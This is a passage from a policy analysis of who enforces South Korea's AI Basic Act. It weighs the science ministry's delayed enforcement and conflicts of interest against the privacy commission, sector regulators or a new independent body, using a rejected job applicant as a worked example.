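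The threshold may also miss some dangerous systems. Park notes that models increasingly gain ability by doing more computation while they answer a question, but the Korean figure counts only computation used in training. A company could therefore offer a highly capable system without reaching 10<sup>26</sup>. California and the European Union also measure risk by training computation, so their rules have the same weakness.

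### A year without fines

The ministry will not impose fines for at least a year from 22 January 2026, and during that time it will investigate only serious cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights abuses. Companies already have to obey the Act, because the delay is ministry policy and not an amendment.

In April 2025 Hwang Jeong-a, a former scientist on the Assembly's science committee, introduced a bill to postpone enforcement by three years. The bill did not win enough support in the committee, and in July the ministry denied that it had decided on such a postponement. The ministry later adopted a shorter delay on its own authority.

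The exception for serious cases leaves much to the ministry's judgment. If a patient died after a high-impact system gave a wrong diagnosis, officials would have an obvious reason to investigate. But a job applicant rejected by a biased system would have to persuade them that the rejection was a human rights abuse. The ministry's draft decree also allowed officials to skip an investigation if they already had enough evidence or if someone had complained for an improper purpose.

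It is unclear how many systems the ministry has confirmed as high-impact, or whether it has issued any corrective orders. The ministry promised in advance not to impose any fines in 2026, so the number of fines that year would be weak evidence of its willingness to punish companies.

More is known about its advice to companies. The ministry opened a support desk for the Act. Weekly consultations had fallen to a third of their earlier level, according to a ZDNet Korea headline from 31 March listed beneath 이's report on the review of the Act. Companies may have got the answers they needed, or stopped worrying once they knew fines were a year away.

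Some delay is reasonable because the law is new. The ministry issued the final Decree on 21 January 2026, the day before the Act took effect. In a December 2025 survey by Startup Alliance, 98% of 101 Korean AI start-ups did not feel ready to comply (cited in Lee, 2026, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*). An independent regulator would probably have given companies time too.

But the ministry caused part of this shortage of time by releasing a draft decree on 8 September 2025, when it had planned to do so by the end of June. Lee recommends introducing enforcement in stages, with higher penalties, instead of extending the delay. The law's newness would be a weaker reason for an extension beyond January 2027, because companies would already have had the final rules for a year.

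### Who does the work?

A staff shortage may explain some of the delay. In 2025 Asia Business Daily's *Government Promoting AI, Only One Person in Charge of AI Law* reported that a single official was drafting the decree with a lawyer's help. The ministry had 45 people working on AI policy. The newspaper compared this with the European Union's AI Office, which planned to hire more than 140 people that year, though that office serves 27 countries.

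The account of one overworked official leaves out some of the help the ministry had. It had also convened about 80 experts to support the work, and it gave the drafting of the guidelines to subordinate agencies. For example, NIA drafted the guideline on high-impact AI, and the AI Safety Institute drafted the one on large models. By November 2025, the ministry listed an AI Safety and Trust Policy Division, under its director of AI policy, as responsible for the decree.

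It is unclear how many officials now enforce the Act. The 45 people counted in 2025 worked on AI policy as a whole, so the shortage presumably slowed promotion as well as regulation. But the ministry decides how to divide its staff between the two, and it could not move an independent regulator's staff to an urgent industrial project.

### Orders to repair the law

Item 34 of the government's own action plan, which the National AI Strategy Committee first released in draft in December 2025, states that the Act's regulatory provisions and the draft rules "lack clarity, equity, enforceability, and international consistency". The committee had considered postponing the Act but settled for later amendments because a postponement would have required the Assembly's cooperation.

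Park, who helped shape Item 34, describes two sets of instructions to the ministry. The first concerns the Decree and guidelines, which the ministry can change by itself:

- distinguish between kinds of users according to how they use AI;
- exclude general-purpose models from the high-impact category;
- decide who is responsible after someone substantially modifies a system;
- reduce deployment duties for companies that only supply AI;
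- simplify records and reports, and remove duties that are technically impractical or duplicate other laws.

The second set requires amendments to the Act. The ministry is to change whom the law protects from users to affected persons. It must also divide duties clearly among developers, distributors and deployers, limit developers' responsibility for what others do with their systems, and improve the rules on notices and labels.

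Item 34 would therefore lighten some duties while giving the hospital's patient a stronger claim to protection. It shows that a body above the ministry can identify a basic fault in the law and order a correction, but the ministry that wrote the guidelines is left to make it.

The ministry began its review in late March 2026, two months after the Act took effect. According to 이's report, the three divisions of its research group discuss problems separately, then try to reconcile their views in a full meeting. Division leaders joined the drafting group because written minutes did not fully convey what people meant. The drafters are also considering AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, and physical AI such as robots.

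This process is broader than one official writing a decree, and civil society has a formal place in it. But the ministry consults other government bodies on the result and decides what to pursue. In mid-November, halfway through the quarter in which the ministry had planned to act, the government was still promising to improve the Act to support innovation by companies, according to another headline listed under ZDNet Korea's seminar report.

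Changes that promote AI have moved faster. Newspim's *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과* (2026) reported in October that an amendment had passed requiring state-funded projects to share their AI training data through the government's AI Hub. The difference in speed fits the critics' account of the ministry's priorities, but a simpler explanation is that few people oppose sharing public data, while any new division of duties will leave some companies worse off.

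Members of the Assembly have their own proposals, and 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지*, counts nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026. One would let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security, and another would make operators set limits on what AI agents may do. A third would treat AI that assigns work and manages employees as high-impact. Other bills would instead exempt minor edits, such as colour correction, from the labelling duty or make more data available for training.

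The strategy committee set the government's general direction on 6 November. Under it, ministries should amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before they propose new ones, 김 (2026) reports in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선*. They should also clarify existing standards for companies before adding duties. They should legislate quickly if misuse of AI creates a real danger to life, safety or basic rights that current law cannot handle. Defence and security, which the Act exempts, may get a separate law.

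The committee wanted order because members had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in all four years of the previous Assembly. Its preference for clarity over new duties may help companies, but it could hinder the change from protecting users to protecting affected persons, which would probably give deployers new duties.

No change of supervisor appears in Item 34's list of changes, the reported terms of the November framework, or the bills that 안 describes. The Assembly may therefore give the hospital's patient new rights in 2027 but leave the science ministry to enforce them.

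## Could the privacy commission, sector regulators or a new body do it better?

Each alternative to the science ministry would fix a different weakness. The privacy commission is more independent, sector regulators know more about the harms in their fields, and a new body could enforce the whole Act without also promoting the industry.

ITIF and Park want sector regulators to handle most AI regulation, while four civic groups asked in 2024 for an independent authority. No comparable campaign supports the PIPC. The closest proposal is in *Legal Frameworks for Enhancing the Lawfulness of Personal Data Processing* (2025), a study by KLRI, a state-funded legal research institute. It recommends joint supervision by the AI and privacy authorities, with privacy law taking priority wherever AI uses personal data.

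Recent bills have mostly concerned matters other than who enforces the Act. The Act's first amendment merged nine bills, but none of the changes that MLex (2025) lists concerns enforcement responsibility. No bill that Digital Policy Alert recorded in June and July 2026 has a change of enforcer as its stated subject.

The cost column below is a rough judgement, not an estimate from any of the proposals.

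| | Independence | Expertise | Coverage | Powers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Science ministry** | Low, since it funds the industry | AI models and security | The whole Act | Orders; fines up to 30 million won | Lowest |
| **PIPC** | High in law | Personal data | AI that uses personal data | Orders; much larger fines for many privacy breaches | Moderate |
| **Sector regulators** | Varies | Harms in their own fields | Gaps between fields | Vary by field | Each needs AI staff |
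| **New body** | Depends on its statute | Must recruit or take over staff | Could be the whole Act | Depends on its statute | Highest at first |

### The privacy commission

*South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals, argues that meaningful oversight of AI will come from outside the Act. The privacy commission (PIPC) is the obvious candidate because it already investigates AI companies.

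The PIPC has been independent since August 2020. Before then, the interior ministry and the broadcasting regulator enforced much of privacy law, and it mostly deliberated and advised. The National Assembly transferred those agencies' enforcement powers to it and made it a central government agency. It sits under the prime minister, but the Personal Information Protection Act stops the prime minister from directing its investigations and penalties. Parties in the Assembly recommend five of its nine commissioners.

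Even so, the privacy commission and the science ministry draw on the same small group of experts. Song Kyung-hee, who became the commission's chair in 2025, had earlier worked on AI policy at the ministry.

The PIPC's best-known AI case concerned Iruda, a chatbot that a start-up trained on people's private messages. In 2021 the commission fined the company and ordered it to correct its practices. In Kim's interview, Chang Yeo-kyung of the Institute for Digital Rights recalls that the PIPC asked how many of the people were under 14, and the company said it had kept no record. The power to demand information is of little use if companies don't have to record it, so the AI Basic Act's record-keeping duty for high-impact AI could help the PIPC too.

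In February 2025 the PIPC announced a suspension of new downloads of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek over privacy concerns. The Future of Privacy Forum also reports that the PIPC's plans for that year included inspecting AI agents and reviewing how AI-based legal and recruitment services use personal data.

The PIPC can impose much larger fines than the ministry. Since 2023 the ordinary limit for serious privacy breaches has been 3% of a company's total turnover, and the Assembly has since moved to allow up to 10% in the most serious cases. In August 2025 the commission fined SK Telecom about 135 billion won over a data leak, roughly 4,500 times the AI Basic Act's maximum. But privacy law sets these limits, so they would not apply if the PIPC simply took over enforcement of the AI Basic Act.

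Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act, in force since March 2024, also lets people directly contest some decisions that a fully automated system makes using personal data. They can ask for an explanation, and they can refuse a decision that seriously affects their rights or duties. The organisation must then set the decision aside or have a person reconsider it, unless it has a good reason not to. The right to refuse does not apply if the person consented, a statute provides for the decision or a contract requires it. An organisation that wrongly ignores a request risks a fine of up to 30 million won, which is no higher than the maximum under the AI Basic Act.

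These rights don't apply when a person takes a real part in the decision. The ministry's guideline on high-impact AI draws a similar line for hiring, so software that ranks candidates for a manager can fall outside both. Chang describes the same weakness in European privacy law. That law's stronger protection did not cover partly automated decisions, so drivers for the ride-hailing company Ola could use it only because the company's decision was fully automated. The European Union's later directive on platform work dropped the word "fully".

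The PIPC's main limitation is that it supervises only personal data. It can investigate whether a developer lawfully collected medical records, but not whether an AI system controls a water plant safely. The Assembly could widen the PIPC's mandate, but the commission would then need engineers and safety specialists as well as privacy lawyers.

The PIPC also has a promotional role. In August 2023 it announced a policy of reducing privacy risks while making data available for AI innovation, with quick legal advice for companies. Bills that KLRI examined would go further by letting developers reuse original personal data without new consent if the commission approved. The PIPC could then have to investigate a use of data it had approved, a milder version of the ministry's conflict.

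The PIPC does not appear to have asked for the ministry's role. In July 2026 it arranged a call on AI governance among five data protection authorities (PIPC, 2026), but sharing methods with foreign counterparts does not amount to seeking control of the AI Basic Act.

### The regulators of each field

Park objects to a single set of duties for all the harms AI can cause, because they remain very different from one another. Wrong diagnoses, unfair loan decisions and train crashes were all problems before AI, and existing regulators already deal with them, though AI changes how they happen.

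Article 34 of the AI Basic Act illustrates the problem. It requires explanations and human oversight for all high-impact AI, but meeting those requirements involves different work for different companies. Park argues that a useful explanation in hiring sets out the criteria for the decision, and that the employer should have a person involved in making it. For a safety system, an explanation should cover standards, test methods and records of past incidents, and the developer should make it possible for someone to step in during an emergency.

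ITIF's *Korea's Basic AI Act Risks Stalling the Engine It Seeks to Build* (2025) adds that each field's regulators should set benchmarks and judge results, while technical institutes design the tests. Some of this work has begun in finance, where the Financial Services Commission has guidelines on developing, using and securing AI, according to the legal guide Chambers.

General-purpose models are harder to assign to one regulator because the same model can answer questions about medicine, loans and employment law, and a fault in it can affect all three. The developer repeats work if every regulator tests the model, but nobody tests it if each regulator waits for another to do so. Park would keep such models out of the high-impact category but refine the separate safety duty for the largest ones, so a central regulator would still be necessary.

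Schools, shops and call centres could also all use software marketed as able to read emotions from faces, and no single ministry supervises all of them. The special laws Chang wants for separate fields could cover some of these uses, but each would take time and could leave new gaps.

Sector regulators also have conflicts of interest. The transport ministry both promotes and regulates self-driving cars, and some ministries use AI themselves. In Heinrich Böll Stiftung's *South Korea Faces Discussion and Concerns Regarding an ‘AI-Based Society’*, Chang describes a project by the Justice Ministry, which is responsible for immigration, to track suspicious behaviour at airports. Technology companies trained their systems on about 170 million immigration records before public criticism stopped the project. Although the PIPC is independent, it did not respond severely. In 2022 it found most of the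 data use lawful and fined the ministry 1 million won for failing to disclose its contractors.

Sector regulators also compete for jurisdiction. Park notes that the media and communications regulator issued a guideline in January 2026 treating AI services as broadly subject to telecommunications law. Moving AI rules out of the science ministry could therefore lead to several regulators overreaching instead of one.

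Park accepts that coordination between Korean ministries is weak. He would have the science ministry write general guidelines and the National AI Strategy Committee keep the ministries' amendments to their own laws consistent. The government's action plan describes a council that could help with this, made up of vice-minister-level AI officers from each ministry. The president's senior secretary for AI chairs the council, so it could settle overlaps quickly but would not provide independent oversight.

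### A new independent body

In their joint opinion of October 2024, the civic groups proposed an independent authority that would take complaints from people harmed by AI, appoint competent organisations to certify AI systems and keep checking those organisations' work. The opinion does not specify who would appoint the authority's leaders, how large it would be or whether it would take over the science ministry's agencies.

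South Korea has separated regulators from promoters before, with mixed results. The closest precedent is nuclear power, where a predecessor of the science ministry both supported research and regulated safety until 2011. After the Fukushima disaster in Japan, the government moved safety regulation to a new Nuclear Safety and Security Commission, which opened that October.

The new nuclear commission was independent, but it could still be kept unaware of accidents. In February 2012 the Kori 1 reactor lost all power during maintenance, and its operators hid this from the commission for about a month. A year later an incoming government planned to put the commission under a new science ministry, and placed it under the prime minister only after opposition. An AI regulator would similarly need companies to be required to report accidents, and a statute that makes its independence hard to reverse.

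The PIPC took over functions that ministries already performed in its 2020 reform, which suggests that a new enforcer need not start from nothing. An AI regulator could likewise take staff from the ministry and the AI Safety Institute, although the ministry would lose expertise that it uses for promotion. Strong outside pressure drove both the PIPC's reform and the reform of nuclear regulation. Fukushima made the danger of combining promotion and regulation obvious, and South Korea wanted the European Union to recognise its privacy protection as adequate, which required a credible independent authority. There is not yet equally strong pressure to reform AI regulation.

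The European Union doesn't require its members to create a new AI agency. Képviselői Információs Szolgálat's *A mesterséges intelligencia rendelet végrehajtása* (2025), a Hungarian parliamentary briefing, explains that each country must name at least one authority to supervise the market and one to oversee the bodies that certify AI. Any public body can qualify. Article 70 of the EU AI Act requires these authorities to act independently and impartially, and to have adequate staff and money. For some sensitive uses, including in policing and migration, the supervisor must be a data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions of independence.

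A ministry can therefore hold the role in Europe, but this draws similar criticism there. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI office should be independent* (2025) reports that Ireland's AI office was then part of the enterprise department. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked for an independent body with its own budget and commissioner, a more specific proposal than the Korean groups' one.

### A rejected job applicant

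Suppose an employer rejects a woman after software scores her video interview, and she suspects that the software marks women down. She doesn't know how it scored anyone else. Four bodies could help her today, but each deals with a different part of the problem.

| Body | What it could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Science ministry** | Investigate the developer or reseller for breaches such as missing human oversight, and order a correction | The system must count as high-impact; the employer is a "user" without duties |
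| **PIPC** | Enforce her right to an explanation and check the use of her data | The right requires a fully automated decision; privacy law does not settle whether a score is discriminatory |
| **Labour ministry** | Investigate sex discrimination in recruitment under equal employment law | It needs evidence about how the software treats other applicants |
| **NHRC** | Investigate the employer for discrimination and recommend a remedy | The employer can refuse |

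The NHRC rejected a complaint about Iruda because the chatbot was not human, according to Chang. This applicant could avoid that problem by complaining about the employer, but getting an answer from the employer might be harder. Chang says that when people asked public institutions why their recruitment software had rejected someone, the institutions replied only that the software came from another company and had given the person a B.

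The applicant may not even know that the employer used AI. Three bills in 2023 would have made employers tell applicants in advance, as Shin & Kim record, but none became law before that Assembly's term ended. Proving bias would probably require the scores of many male and female applicants, which no single applicant has.

Putting the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) in charge of the AI Basic Act would let one body examine both a person's data and the developer's records. The commission would still need to learn about employment. Chang cites an International Labour Organization report that found privacy regulators often don't understand the particular problems of workplaces.

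The labour ministry knows hiring better than the science ministry does. A special law on AI in hiring could make employers disclose the software, compare its results for men and women, and explain decisions even when a manager made the final choice. It could also give unions a right to information, as the EU's platform work directive does, so that applicants and workers wouldn't each have to build a case alone.

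A new independent body could investigate the developer and the employer together, but only if the Assembly imposed duties on employers. Even with a fully independent regulator, the employer would owe this applicant nothing under the present Act and guideline. She would gain more from a law that covers employers than from moving the existing duties to another office.

A separate law on AI in public administration will help somewhat when the employer is a public institution. Park notes that from 28 February 2027 it will require public bodies to assess the effects of the AI they use.

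### Changes that would leave the ministry in charge

The science ministry could put its investigators in a separate unit with its own budget and a fixed-term head. Officials who fund AI companies would have no access to open cases. This would be quick and cheap, but the minister would still control careers in the ministry and sign its orders. Publishing the number of complaints, and the reasons for dropping them, would make favouritism easier to detect.

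The Assembly could also make consultation compulsory. Article 33 already allows the minister to set up an expert committee to advise on whether a system is high-impact. The Assembly could require the minister to appoint one, with members from the PIPC, the labour ministry and the NHRC, and to publish reasons for rejecting its advice. Chang's proposal to involve the NHRC in impact assessments would serve a similar purpose.

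The EU AI Act goes further. Its Article 77 lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights demand the documents that companies must keep about high-risk AI. If South Korea gave the NHRC and the labour ministry the same access to records kept under Article 34 of its AI Basic Act, they could investigate a hiring system without waiting for the science ministry to act.

Outside review would be the most direct check on the ministry's discretion. A panel could re-examine complaints that the ministry declined to investigate and order it to reopen them. The National AI Strategy Committee would be a poor choice because it also promotes AI. MLex's *South Korea civil society submits comments on AI action plan* (2026) reports that 17 groups criticised the committee's draft plan for neglecting risks and companies' accountability.

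One of the bills before the Assembly in 2024, from the lawmaker Hwang Hee, proposed a committee to mediate AI disputes. Mediation could help people who cannot afford a lawsuit or prove exactly how a system harmed them. But neither a mediator nor a review panel could help job applicants who never learn that software rejected them, so employers would still have to tell them.
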